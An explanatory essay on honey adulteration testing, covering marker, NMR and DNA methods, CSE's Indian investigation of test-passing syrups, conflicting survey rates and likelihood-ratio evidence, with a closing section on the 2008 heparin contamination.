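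Suppose a syrup contains *m* milligrams of a marker per kilogram and makes up a share *s* of the blend. The blend then contains *s* × *m*, and a laboratory that can detect *d* milligrams per kilogram will miss the syrup whenever *s* × *m* is less than *d*. With a detection limit of 1 and a syrup containing 10, the laboratory catches any blend with at least 10% syrup. If the maker gets the marker down to 1.5, a blend can be almost two-thirds syrup and still pass. (These figures are invented.)

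A more sensitive instrument helps only until the syrup maker removes more of the marker. The maker can also change the raw material, since a test for rice syrup does not detect syrup from beet or cassava.

Chemists also have to find each marker first, by comparing syrups with genuine honey and looking for a compound that only the syrups contain. Until they have done that for a new syrup, a laboratory testing for the existing markers may not detect it.

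### Comparing the whole profile

Fingerprint tests can detect adulteration even when the adulterant is unknown. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) profiling, a laboratory puts a honey sample in a strong magnetic field and sends radio pulses through it. The hydrogen nuclei respond at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks, and the size of the peaks shows how much of it is present. A single run covers many compounds and needs little preparation, though NMR is less sensitive to traces than mass spectrometry.

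Software then compares the spectrum with a database of genuine honeys. It may detect one compound outside its normal range, or a combination of amounts that is unusual even though each is normal by itself. An expert decides whether added syrup is the likely reason.

Syrup adds its own compounds to honey and dilutes the honey's. A limit on a single compound often misses this dilution. For proline, the main amino acid in honey, one proposed minimum is 180 milligrams per kilogram. If a honey has 300 milligrams per kilogram and a quarter of it is replaced with syrup that contains no proline, the mixture still has 225 and passes. But the same dilution lowers every other honey compound missing from the syrup by a quarter, and a fingerprint test can use all those changes together.

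A fingerprint test is harder to design against than a marker test. A syrup maker can remove one marker without changing anything else, but to pass NMR he has to keep the amounts of many compounds within range at once, usually without knowing how the software weighs them. However, commercial laboratories sell the test, so he could send them trial blends and keep the recipe that passes.

The drawback of this breadth is that the test depends on its database. A genuine honey from a rare flower or an unfamiliar region can look abnormal because the database contains nothing like it. The Knowledge Centre also calls such systems a "black box", because the mathematics determines how much similarity is enough.

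DNA analysis can work as a fingerprint test or as a marker test, which looks for genetic material from the plant used to make the syrup. For *Developing a New Testing Methodology for Honey Authentication*, Anastasiadi, Kevei and colleagues mixed rice and beet syrups into 17 honeys from British bee farmers. They dissolved each sample, spun out the solids, extracted DNA from them and used a reaction that copies only chosen stretches of rice or beet DNA. Blends with as little as 1% syrup were clearly different from the pure honeys.

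The DNA test can detect much smaller amounts of syrup than isotope analysis, which needs about 10% for rice or beet syrup. But the researchers used products from grocers and online shops, plus one rice syrup they cooked themselves, rather than syrups made to pass honey tests. Like other markers, the DNA is a residue, so a more refined syrup may contain less of it.

When used as a fingerprint test, DNA analysis examines all the DNA in the honey, including DNA from pollen, bees and bee gut microbes, and compares the mixture with genuine samples. Laboratories in Latvia and Austria offer this version, but the size of their databases is in dispute.

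Anastasiadi and colleagues also tried a fingerprint test that works through the closed jar. It shines a laser into the honey and measures the scattered light, and a computer model trained on pure and adulterated samples classifies the result. The model wrongly flagged 1.1% of pure samples and missed 3.6% of adulterated ones, all of which contained at least 10% syrup. Its training samples came from 17 honeys and a few syrups, so these error rates may not hold for honey from elsewhere.

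### Syrups advertised by the tests they pass

In 2020 the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a non-profit research and advocacy group in New Delhi, investigated whether sellers in India were using syrups made to pass the official tests. It began with beekeepers, who said the price of raw honey had fallen from 150 rupees a kilogram in 2014–15 to 60 or 70. *The Honey Trap*, published in the CSE-associated magazine Down To Earth, describes what followed.

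CSE's investigators found Chinese suppliers on trading sites such as Alibaba offering fructose syrups that they said would pass honey tests. The advertisements listed the tests, including those for C3 and C4 sugars, rice markers and foreign sugar chains, and some also listed NMR. Posing as an Indian honey trader, CSE wrote to two companies, Wuhu Deli Foods and CNNFoods, and asked for 200 tonnes of syrup that would pass India's tests. Both said they could supply it, and CNNFoods said that most of its clients put 50 to 80% syrup in their honey.

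Wuhu Deli's samples got stuck at customs. CNNFoods sent its samples through Hong Kong in a parcel labelled as paint pigment, and they arrived. CSE also visited a factory in Jaspur, in northern India, that made syrup the trade called "all pass". The owner gave the investigators a free sample and said it would pass everything except NMR. He would bill any order as honey.

The syrups cost between 53 and 71 rupees a kilogram, about the same as raw honey by then. Down To Earth compares them instead with a beekeeper's cost of producing honey, which is 100 rupees or more a kilogram. If the beekeepers were right that syrup had caused the fall in prices, it had lowered the price of honey to about its own, and honest producers could no longer cover their costs.

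Wuhu Deli later denied knowing that the buyer wanted to get around honey tests and said it thought the deal concerned only syrup. CSE (2020) replied that its emails had listed tests that exist only for honey. The company's samples never reached CSE, so nobody tested whether they would pass.

### Six blends sent to the laboratory

CSE's scientists mixed the syrups into raw honey from a beekeeper in Rajasthan and into a branded honey that had already passed the Indian tests. They sent six blends and a sample of the pure raw honey to a laboratory of the National Dairy Development Board in Gujarat. That laboratory was the only accredited one in India able to test honey under the latest rules when it opened in July 2020, according to IndiFoodBev's *India's first honey testing laboratory at NDDB, Anand*.

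The results come from CSE's *Laboratory results of honey testing* (2020). The isotope column gives the largest difference between any two measured components, in parts per thousand.

| Honey | Syrup added | Apparent C4 sugar (limit 7%) | Isotope difference (limit 2.1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | none | 0.0% | 1.7 | pass |
| Raw | 25% Indian | 0.3% | 2.0 | pass |
| Raw | 50% Indian | 2.2% | 0.3 | pass |
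| Raw | 25% Chinese | 0.9% | 0.5 | pass |
| Raw | 75% Chinese | 7.7% | 1.6 | fail |
| Branded | 25% Chinese | 5.1% | 1.1 | pass |
| Branded | 50% Chinese | 1.2% | 0.5 | pass |

The laboratory found no foreign sugar chains in any of the samples. The isotope values were closer together in the raw honey with 50% Indian syrup than in the pure honey, so the adulterated honey looked more genuine by that measure.

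The 75% blend failed only narrowly. A straight line from the pure honey to this blend would cross the official limits between 60% and 70% syrup, which suggests that a CNNFoods client who used 80% would have risked failing. The branded blends are harder to explain, because the one with more syrup had the lower C4 reading. CSE had received two grades of Chinese syrup and may have used a different one in each blend.

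India's food regulator, the FSSAI, objected that CSE had not tested the blends for AFGP, which might have revealed rice syrup. CSE then had two more blends tested, containing 25% and 50% Jaspur syrup, and both passed, according to CSE's *An update* (2021). These results answer the objection for the Indian syrup but not for the Chinese ones.

CSE's experiment was small, but five of its blends passed India's sugar tests, with syrup making up as much as half of the product. One properly made blend would have been enough to show that such syrups exist. However, CSE's report does not give results for proline, pollen or enzyme activity in the blends. India sets minimums for all three, and replacing half the honey with syrup would roughly halve their levels, so some of the blends might have failed the full standard.

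The experiment also doesn't show how many sellers use such syrups. Down To Earth traced more than 11,000 tonnes of fructose syrup, imported over four years, to the Chinese companies that advertised test-passing products. Even if all of it went into honey, it would equal only about 4% of four years of Indian honey production, using the lower of two official estimates. Elsewhere, the article puts fructose imports from China at over 10,000 tonnes a year, which would be about 15% of production. If most Indian honey was at least half syrup, as Down To Earth suggests it could be, factories in India must have supplied most of the syrup.

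### Honey from the shops

To find out what consumers were buying, CSE collected 22 samples of 13 brands from shops in Delhi and online between August and November 2020. The Gujarat laboratory tested one sample of each brand against India's rules. A German laboratory then tested all 22 by NMR and checked them for TMR, a second rice syrup marker, which India had dropped from its rules.

Seventeen of the 22 samples (77%) failed at least one adulteration test, and 16 of them failed NMR. Down To Earth reports that five samples passed NMR, but the laboratory results show six. The count of five leaves out a honey that passed NMR but failed the C4 test with 8.1%, just above the limit.

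Both laboratories tested the same batch of each of the 13 brands, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Passed NMR | Failed NMR |
|---|---|---|
| Passed India's tests for added sugar | 2 | 7 |
| Failed India's tests for added sugar | 1 | 3 |

Dabur, Patanjali, Baidyanath and Zandu were among the seven that passed in India and failed in Germany. This could be because these large brands used syrups designed to pass the Indian tests, or because the German database didn't represent Indian honey well.

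CSE could have helped distinguish between these explanations by sending its own blends and the beekeeper's pure honey for NMR, but its report lists no such tests. TMR offers some independent support, since it showed rice syrup in six of the 16 samples that failed NMR and in none of those that passed.

CSE tested 22 samples from 13 brands, one to three from each, which is too few to support the claim in its press release, *Food Fraud* (2020), that almost all honey brands on the Indian market were adulterated. Nine of the samples were repeats, which CSE took mainly from brands that had already failed or that advertised NMR testing.

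The three brands that CSE cleared of adulteration (Saffola, Markfed Sohna and Nature's Nectar) each failed to meet one of India's quality limits in the Gujarat tests. Saffola had too little pollen, and the other two had too much HMF, a compound that forms when honey is heated. "Passed all tests" therefore referred only to the tests for added sugar, though these failures don't show that the brands contained syrup.

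### The companies and the regulator reply

Dabur said its honey was "100 per cent pure" and met all 22 of the FSSAI's requirements, according to National Herald's *CSE stands by its report on adulteration of honey sold by Dabur*. It also said it was the only company in India with its own NMR equipment, and it published a German NMR report showing that its honey had passed. In the Gujarat tests, however, a Dabur sample had contained too little pollen to measure, below the required 5,000 grains per gram.

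CSE (2020) replied that Dabur had published the output of an NMR machine, with a note that an expert needed to interpret it and no batch number. CSE had identified three batches, and all three had failed. Dabur had also changed its advertising from "NMR tested" honey to honey whose source was NMR tested. But CSE had agreed not to name its German laboratory publicly, so outsiders could not check that laboratory's database or its expert's reasoning either.

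Patanjali's managing director called the study a scheme to promote expensive German machines and reduce India's share of the world honey trade, according to The Swaddle's *77% of India's Most Popular Honey Brands Are Impure, Sugar‑Syrup Concoctions*. But CSE opposed making NMR compulsory because it expected syrup makers to beat that test too. It preferred that the government buy honey in shops, test it and publish the results. Apis India, whose sample had failed in both countries, also published its own laboratory results, according to Down To Earth's *CSE says honey brands sharing their own versions of lab tests*.

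FSSAI (2020) said that NMR would be of limited use because no database of Indian honey existed. It also said that the equipment was expensive, required great skill and would not get enough business to pay for itself. Its scientists considered isotope analysis at least as sensitive as NMR. However, the Export Inspection Council, another government body, had required NMR tests since August 2020 for honey bound for the United States.

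The missing database is a strong objection to CSE's results as well as to any future rule, but it doesn't invalidate the results. Six Indian samples passed NMR, including all three from Saffola, so the German laboratory evidently wasn't rejecting all Indian honey. Still, nobody can say how many of the 16 failures were false alarms.

FSSAI defended dropping TMR by saying the AFGP test was more sensitive, but CSE's results suggest the opposite. The laboratories found TMR in four of the batches they tested for both markers, but found AFGP in only one of those four. Either the AFGP test missed rice syrup in three honeys or the TMR test gave three false positives.

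### What India requires now

India's honey rules had changed repeatedly before the investigation. A 2017 draft introduced tests for C3 and C4 sugars, foreign sugar chains and both rice markers, and the regulator, the FSSAI, adopted them in 2018. In October 2019 it suspended the tests for the rice markers and sugar chains. Down To Earth found no public explanation. NIFTEM (2022), an Indian institute of food technology, says the rice marker AFGP returned once the FSSAI had approved a method for detecting it, so the lack of an agreed method may have been one reason for suspending it.

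The July 2020 standard allows at most 7% apparent C4 sugar and 0.7% foreign sugar chains, and no detectable AFGP. It uses the limits that Elflein and Raezke proposed for the differences between isotope values. The FSSAI's 2024 manual keeps the isotope and sugar-chain tests. The regulator does not appear to have made NMR or TMR compulsory for honey sold in India.

Dua, Bahman and colleagues (2025) collected 98 genuine honeys from 19 botanical sources to check the FSSAI's isotope limits, which had already been in force for years. In *Authentication of Indian Honey Based on Carbon Stable Isotope Ratio Analysis*, they describe the collection as the first isotope database for Indian honey.

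In August 2026 the FSSAI barred Dabur from selling honey and several other foods with "100 per cent" claims, which it considered misleading (Waje, 2026, *FSSAI bans Dabur from selling honey, ghee with '100%' claims*). The order concerned the labels and did not find that the honey contained syrup.

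## Why honey surveys disagree, and when genuine honey fails

Eight of the 13 honeys that CSE had tested in both India and Germany passed in one country and failed in the other. In Food Manufacture's *Honey authenticity*, Michael Walker, who has chaired two British expert groups on honey testing, says published estimates of honey fraud also vary, from 10% to 70% depending on the jurisdiction.

The table compares six surveys. The results for 2015–17 come from Maquet (2018), *Consumer's Trends of Honey Consumption and Honey Adulteration*, and those for 2021–22 from Ždiniaková and colleagues. The American figures come from the FDA and the British ones from Asian Trader's *British beekeepers urge retailers to stock local honey*.

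| Survey | Honey sampled | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2015–17 | 893 honeys, both European and imported | Carbon isotopes of protein and separate sugars | 127 suspicious (14%) |
| EU, 2021–22 | 320 imported consignments | The same isotope test, marker compounds and NMR | 147 suspicious (46%) |
| US, 2021–22 | 144 imported honeys | Carbon isotopes of whole honey and protein | 10% in violation |
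| US, 2022–23 | 107 imported honeys | The same | 3% in violation |
| US, 2025 | 54 domestic and 48 imported honeys | The same | 4 in violation (about 4%) |
| UK, 2024 | 25 jars from shops, nearly all imported | DNA fingerprint | 24 atypical (96%) |

The verdicts in the last column mean different things. The FDA calls a honey violative only after expert review, then blocks the importer or works with the American producer on a recall. The EU laboratory called a honey suspicious if it showed any of several signs of syrup. "Atypical" means only that a honey's DNA did not resemble that of the genuine honeys in one laboratory's database.

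### Why the European rate tripled

The surveys in the first two rows differ too much to show that adulteration in Europe tripled in about five years. The later survey covered only imports, while at least 371 of the 893 honeys in the earlier one were said to come entirely from the EU. The later survey also used more tests, which Ždiniaková and colleagues say may explain its higher rate. The fairest comparison would use the number of the 320 consignments that failed the isotope test alone, but the published totals do not give it.

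The change in the kind of honey sampled probably mattered less. In 2015–17, about 19% of honeys labelled as entirely European were suspicious, compared with 9% of blends of European and imported honey. If the labels were accurate, leaving out European honey would have lowered the rate. But the labels may have been wrong, since a seller who adds syrup to honey may also lie about its origin.

Sources disagree even about the size of the earlier survey. *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases (IHAD)* (2025), a report by a British working group, gives 2,264 samples, about 20% of them non-compliant. The 893 may be only part of that total. About 5% of the samples taken in the UK were non-compliant, mostly because the label named the wrong flowers, and only 1% contained foreign sugars.

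### The 320 consignments

Fifteen EU countries, Norway and Switzerland took the samples for the 2021–22 survey, 84% of them at border posts. They chose consignments at random and tested one lot from each. Ždiniaková and colleagues consider the result a good picture of the honey trade that winter, but warn against generalising from it to any other situation. The survey found 46% of consignments suspicious, but the suspicious share of the honey by weight may differ.

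The laboratory flagged honey from some countries as suspicious much more often than honey from others. It flagged 66 of the 89 Chinese consignments (74%) and 14 of the 15 Turkish ones (93%). Without the Chinese honey, the overall rate would have been 35%. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of imports, even if nobody's behaviour changes. If Chinese honey had made up 10% of the consignments instead of 28%, and the rates for Chinese and other honey had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 39%.

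All ten consignments from the UK were suspicious too, but the paperwork suggested that British companies had only processed honey from other countries.

The laboratory flagged a honey if it broke any of six rules, which covered abnormal isotope differences, two lengths of sugar chain, mannose, difructose anhydride and the rice marker AFGP. Combining tests this way catches more kinds of syrup but also produces more false alarms. If each rule independently flagged 2% of genuine honeys, the six together would flag about 11%.

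A rule requiring at least two markers would have flagged about 65 consignments, or 20% of all those tested, because only 44% of the suspicious honeys had two or more. The tests showed whether a marker was present but not how much syrup the honey contained, so a trace counted as much as a large amount.

NMR confirmed mannose in most, but not all, of the samples where mass spectrometry had found it. Isotope analysis also flagged some honeys without markers, which doesn't prove either test wrong, because a purified syrup can pass one and fail the other. *Detection of Honey Adulteration by Liquid Chromatography—High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* acknowledges that the methods had not been through trials in several laboratories. Nobody therefore knew how often each one failed genuine honey.

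### What the American figures leave out

The FDA designed its surveys to find cheap sweeteners such as cane and maize syrup, and relied on the protein comparison, which had failed to pick out the suspicious consignments in the EU survey. American honey could therefore contain a lot of rice or beet syrup despite the rate of 3% or 4% in the FDA surveys. It may really be purer, but these surveys can't show that.

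The fall from 10% to 3% is also hard to interpret. It represents a drop from about 14 honeys to three, and three explanations fit it:

- Fewer importers were adding syrup.
- The FDA had stopped shipments from the companies it caught in the first survey.
- Some sellers had switched to syrups that the test does not detect.

The rise to about 4% in 2025 amounts to one extra sample, which is too few to show a trend. The FDA says it is working on better methods for detecting undeclared sweeteners.

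### One true rate, three reported rates

Suppose a market sells 1,000 honeys, 200 of which contain added syrup, and three laboratories test them all. The first uses a test that detects only maize and cane syrup. The second looks for many markers and flags a honey if it finds any of them. The third compares each honey with a database that has no samples from most of the countries the honeys come from. The error rates are invented.

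| Test | Adulterated honeys that fail | Genuine honeys that fail | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize and cane syrup only | 30 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 4% |
| Any one of many markers | 170 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 25% |
| Incomplete database | 190 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 67% |

The true rate is 20% in every row. The first laboratory reports too little adulteration because of its false passes, and the third reports too much because of its false alarms. The second reports close to the true rate, but almost a third of the honeys it flags are genuine. A survey can therefore give a roughly correct rate and still be poor evidence against any particular seller.

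If *a* is the adulterated share of the market, *p* the share of adulterated honeys that pass and *f* the share of genuine honeys that fail, then:

reported rate = *a* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate *a*. Without them, the EU's 46% is compatible with very different values of *a*. If the tests missed 40% of adulterated honeys and failed only 2% of genuine ones, about three-quarters of the consignments contained syrup. If the tests missed 5% of adulterated honeys and failed 30% of genuine ones, about a quarter contained syrup. According to the Government Chemist's *Understanding honey fraud and the role of authenticity testing* (2026), differences between test methods are one reason the extent of honey fraud remains unclear.

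### How genuine honey can contain a marker

After the EU results came out, Britain's environment ministry (Defra) and Food Standards Agency asked five experts to review the methods. In *Review of methods applied in the 'From the Hives' survey*, Walker, Elahi, Charlton and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "suspicious", which readers could mistake for proof. They preferred to say that a result flagged a honey for further investigation.

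They also ranked the tests by how much weight each deserved. The table shows their ranking, along with reasons they or the EU laboratory give for why genuine honey can fail.

| Finding | How it could occur without added syrup | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal isotope differences | Natural variation, especially in manuka honey | High |
| AFGP | Leftover bee feed, or traces from cross-contamination | High |
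| Difructose anhydride | Heating the honey | Undecided |
| Long sugar chains | Honeydew, or nectar sugars that bees had not finished breaking down | Low |
| Mannose | Certain flowers, such as linden and chestnut, or yeast in the honey | Low |

The two findings at the bottom of the table were the most common reasons for classing a honey as suspicious in the EU survey, which is the strongest reason to think that 46% is too high. The reviewers could not say how much too high, because the EU laboratory had not published its detection limits for mannose, AFGP or difructose anhydride. A very sensitive instrument would detect natural traces of mannose that a less sensitive one would miss.

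Some of the Turkish results may have such an explanation. Turkey produces a great deal of pine honey, which bees make from honeydew. Honeydew honey naturally contains mannose and can contain long sugar chains. Ždiniaková and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 Turkish samples were honeydew honey.

Leftover bee feed is another possible source of markers. Beekeepers often have to give their bees syrup when there is no nectar, and some of it may remain in the hive. The reviewers suggested it could persist for up to eight weeks, though they knew of no published evidence for that figure. They also thought syrup below 5 to 10% of a honey was unlikely to be fraud. That threshold may be too generous, since at 2021 prices a seller could profit from replacing a tenth of a honey with rice syrup.

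### Honey harvested early and dried by machine

British importers have a broader explanation for the Chinese results. In China and other humid countries, beekeepers often take honey from the hive before the bees have dried it, and processors finish drying it by machine. The bees' enzymes then have less time to break down the longer sugars from the nectar, so some may survive. Wet honey can also contain more yeast, whose cell walls could release mannose, and the drying equipment could heat some of the honey enough to form difructose anhydride. This method alone might therefore produce three of the markers in honey that contains no syrup.

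The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The IHAD working group says that nobody has shown by experiment that early harvesting releases mannose from yeast. In a 2020 study that the group discusses, Schievano and colleagues found mannose in all 15 Chinese acacia honeys they bought in Italy and in none of the 46 European ones. But they found none in a sixteenth Chinese honey, which came from an authenticated source. One sample isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Chinese acacia honey need not contain mannose. Schievano and colleagues thought that beekeepers might have overfed their bees with syrup while nectar was available.

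Drying also can't easily explain why a Chinese honey would fail the isotope test, since removing water should leave the carbon in the sugars unchanged.

If a product has no added syrup but a machine did most of the drying, a marker test that reports syrup is wrong. The product might still not legally count as honey, because the EU definition requires the bees to dry it. Whether the result is a false alarm depends on whether the test is meant to check for added syrup or for honey made only by bees.

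### Databases that outsiders can't inspect

Fingerprint tests can give a false alarm even when a honey contains no marker. In November 2019 Tesco withdrew its own-label honey after Richmond Council, a London local authority, had it tested by NMR. Adrian Charlton, a scientist at the British testing and research company Fera, told The Grocer that the honey had probably failed because of a poor database. He said Fera had tested Tesco honey and found it "absolutely fine". David Hoyland of the British Honey Association agreed that the databases did not reflect how much honey varies between sources and seasons.

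Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, disagreed. He pointed out that NMR was not a new method and thought it wrong to assume the result was incorrect. If the test had been independently validated, he said, Tesco should carry out a full audit. Neither the council nor the Food Standards Agency could say who had run the test or whether anyone had checked the sample by another method, so the published information doesn't show who was right.

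Charlton and Hoyland later served on the five-member panel that reviewed the EU methods. Their earlier position is relevant, but the panel's main points about mannose and missing detection limits do not depend on their authority. The EU laboratory itself had reported that some honeys may contain mannose naturally.

The same month, officials, companies and scientists met in London to discuss NMR tests for honey. The Government Chemist's *UK Honey Authenticity Seminar Report* (2020) explains that they could not simply return to older tests, because these detected cane sugar reasonably well but not beet sugar. Two database owners offered to let regulators inspect their databases, but only in disputes over formal enforcement. A year later, the press reported more doubtful results, for 13 honeys. The Food Standards Agency then commissioned a review of the test methods, according to Mumford's *From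 beehive to jar, the complexities of honey authenticity* (2022).

False alarms can be expensive even if no regulator acts on them. The IHAD working group mentions an anecdotal report that Australian honey sales fell by 15 to 30% after bad publicity about NMR results, costing the industry more than $10 million. Honest producers would have shared that loss whether or not the results were right.

### The DNA survey of British shops

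The test that produced the highest rate in the table also depends on a database. In 2024 the Honey Authenticity Network UK, a campaign group, sent 30 honeys to Celvia, a laboratory in Estonia. Celvia reads 1 to 20 million DNA fragments from a 100-gram sample and compares the mix of organisms with its database, which then covered more than 500 genuine honeys.

All five honeys from British beekeepers were typical, as was one supermarket honey, also British. The other 24 jars were atypical. Quinn reported this under the headline *Nine-in-ten pots of British honey 'fail authenticity tests'*, although the only honeys that passed were British.

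This clean split is the survey's main weakness. It could appear because every imported jar contained syrup, or because the database had too few genuine honeys from the exporting countries. *Honey bulk DNA metagenomic analysis to identify honey biological composition* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the same kind of analysis, used 266 Estonian honeys and only 103 from elsewhere. The campaigners could have tested the second explanation by including honey collected directly from beekeepers in China, Mexico or Ukraine. If those samples had tested as typical, the shop results would be much more convincing.

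Blending makes comparison harder still, because a jar may combine honeys from several countries in proportions that no reference sample shares. Anastasiadi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by adding syrup to known honeys. They could then check each verdict against what was in the sample, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a jar from a shop is genuine.

British importers and packers responded by asking for an assessment based on more than one kind of evidence. Latvia's national beekeeping society reported in 2025 that 14 of 20 honeys from local shops had failed Celvia's test. Government agencies refused to recognise the findings because the method was not accredited, according to bb.lv's *The Dispute Over 'Fake' Honey Continues in Latvia* (2026).

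### What accreditation adds

Celvia's test is now accredited to ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Latvian media reported the news on 7 May, and American Bee Journal published the company's announcement, *Honey DNA Analysis Test Receives ISO 17025 Accreditation* (2026), on 1 June.

Accreditation means that an outside body has checked the laboratory's competence to carry out the test. It gives a customer better reason to believe that staff handled the sample correctly, followed a documented method and would get a similar result if they repeated the test. That answers the Latvian agencies' stated objection.

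It doesn't establish that the database represents the world's honey, or that an atypical honey contains syrup. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for imported honey, and the company says the test doesn't specify how a honey may have been adulterated. The IHAD working group recommends accrediting methods but treats accrediting opinions as a further step, because disputes are usually about what a result means.

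The test could also pass adulterated honey. A seller who mixes syrup into real honey doesn't need to imitate the honey's DNA, which Celvia says nobody can do. If the syrup were pure enough to contain no DNA, the mixture would have less DNA than the original honey but the same proportions from each organism.

Before the accreditation, Celvia's project manager Kairi Raime argued that the test was no less reliable without it, according to Research in Estonia's *Honey and sick bees* (2025). She was right that accreditation does not change how a test performs. The EU laboratory's methods for the 2021–22 survey were not accredited either, so a regulator who rejects Celvia's earlier results only because they lacked accreditation should also be cautious about the survey's 46% figure.

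### Weighing several kinds of evidence

British policy is to treat most honey tests as a reason to investigate. The Food Standards Agency's *Exploring new methods to protect honey authenticity in the UK* (2025) says that no single test can definitively confirm that honey is authentic, and advises a weight-of-evidence approach that combines test results with other information about the product. According to New Food's *From beehive to jar*, local authority officials respond to a bad NMR result by tracing the honey back towards the hive, collecting any other test results and talking to the business, and they should not take enforcement action on the NMR result alone.

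Tracing can show that a packer sold more honey than he bought, even if his syrup passes laboratory tests. But investigations take time, and an honest packer with a long chain of suppliers may have incomplete records.

The IHAD working group tried to make the laboratory's part of the evidence easier to judge with a framework of 150 questions for database owners. The questions cover how owners chose their reference samples, how they know the honeys are genuine and whether the collection represents different flowers, regions and seasons. One owner who went through the questions could answer most of them fairly easily. However, the framework is not government policy, and the group lists owners' reluctance to open their databases as one obstacle to using it.

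It also recommends that laboratories report a likelihood ratio when they allege adulteration:

likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if the honey is adulterated / chance of the finding if it is genuine

For AFGP, the group used two Chinese studies that had found none in 160 and 106 genuine honeys. Since the next honey might still contain some, the group assumed that 1 in 107 would, and that the chance of finding the marker in adulterated honey was 95%. That gives a ratio of about 105. Combining the two studies raises it to about 256, without any new finding about syrup. The strength of a marker as evidence therefore depends partly on how many genuine honeys chemists have tested without finding it.

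The ratio for mannose depends heavily on the share of genuine honeys assumed to contain it. If the share is 1%, the ratio is 95. The group also considered 8%, the share of 5,300 honeys in which one laboratory had found mannose, and 25%, based on the 15 Chinese honeys among the 61 in the acacia study. These shares reduce the ratio to 12 and 4, respectively, but they apply only if the honeys were genuine.

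The probability that a honey is adulterated depends on both the likelihood ratio and how common adulteration is. The last column below assumes that 20% of comparable honeys contain syrup, as in the earlier example.

| Genuine honeys with mannose | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a honey with mannose is adulterated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 96% |
| 8% | 12 | 75% |
| 25% | 4 | 50% |

Even these figures are probably too high, because the group again assumed that 95% of adulterated honeys would contain mannose. It chose that number for illustration, and some syrups contain no mannose. If only a third of adulterated honeys contained it, the ratio in the last row would fall to 1.3, and an investigator would learn almost nothing from finding mannose.

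The group suggests that laboratories could multiply the ratios for independent findings, and gives mannose and long sugar chains as an example. But if early harvesting and drying can produce both, a genuine honey with one is more likely to have the other. Multiplying their ratios would then overstate the case against the honeys whose producers say the tests wrongly flag them.

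## Heparin, vanilla and spices

The nitrogen test for milk and the isotope tests for honey measure what a product contains. Tests of what a product does can also be cheated. Regulators judged the blood thinner heparin mainly by such a test until 2008, when patients fell ill from a cheap substitute that had passed it. Laboratories test vanilla by measuring isotopes in a single pure compound, and buyers judge ground spices by eye.

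### A drug judged by its effect

Doctors use heparin to prevent blood clots during heart surgery and dialysis, and manufacturers extract it mostly from pig intestines. It is a mixture of sugar chains that vary in length and in number of sulfate groups, so no single formula describes it. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that regulators therefore judged it mainly by its biological activity. They accepted a sample if it delayed clotting as strongly as a known standard.

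This proxy test measured something close to the target quality, since doctors give heparin to delay clotting. It relied on the assumption that anything mixed into heparin would dilute it and lower the reading. That is true of an inert filler, which has a *k* of zero in the formula *q* + *ka*.

The substitute, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), had a positive *k*. It is made by adding sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, an inexpensive arthritis supplement. OSCS resembles heparin and also delays clotting. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told reporters that OSCS "mimics heparin's activities, and therefore appears to be heparin" in standard tests, according to BioPharm International.

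### How patients' reactions led to the contaminant

In January 2008 the FDA learned that dialysis patients were having sudden allergic-type reactions. Investigators at first suspected a medical device. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 used heparin made by Baxter, but only one of the other 23 did. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (2008) reports 152 reactions in 113 patients from 13 states between November 2007 and the end of January 2008. Investigators knew the heparin lot for 54 of these reactions, and 52 of the 54 followed a dose containing oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS).

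The FDA lacked the equipment and expertise to identify the contaminant on its own, so it brought in outside scientists. They used NMR, which honey laboratories also use, and found a peak that pure heparin does not have. They also used capillary electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls molecules through a narrow tube. The contaminant, OSCS, moves differently from heparin because it carries more sulfate and therefore more charge. The FDA published screening methods on 6 March and named OSCS on 17 March, about ten weeks after the first report.

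Two of the scientists were paid consultants to companies associated with the contaminated heparin. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, criticises the FDA for not dealing with these ties. The ties cast little doubt on the identification of the contaminant, because the researchers matched it to OSCS made in a laboratory and other groups later confirmed the result.

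Before the FDA had a precise test, its screening methods probably flagged some good heparin. These false alarms could also have harmed patients by causing a shortage, because Baxter supplied about half the US market. In early February the FDA had Baxter postpone a wider recall for three weeks, until another company could make up the shortfall. Meanwhile it advised doctors who had only Baxter's heparin to give the lowest necessary dose and to give it slowly.

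Companies that tested stored samples found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006, a year and a half before the outbreak. It may have gone unnoticed partly because most patients tolerated it. According to *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections*, patients probably received millions of contaminated doses, but doctors reported only hundreds of reactions. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* reports that a Brazilian hospital used heparin containing about 5% OSCS and saw no allergic reactions or sudden falls in blood pressure. In laboratory tests, that OSCS did not trigger the reaction that had harmed patients elsewhere.

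Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) activates proteins in the blood that release bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* cites experiments in which OSCS sharply lowered the blood pressure of rats and pigs. A drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the fall, which is good evidence that bradykinin caused it.

### How many patients died

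The number of deaths is much less certain than the cause of the reactions. Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, report several deaths in the United States. The Brazilian article reports 81, and Devlin and colleagues report more than 100 in North America.

The FDA reviewed 94 reports of deaths in patients who had received heparin. It classed heparin as a probable or likely cause only if a reaction began within an hour of the dose and neither illness nor another drug was a likely explanation. The table uses GAO figures to combine the FDA's findings with what the agency knew about the heparin.

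| Was heparin the cause? | Contaminated | Not contaminated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable or likely | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Possible | 2 | 0 | 4 |
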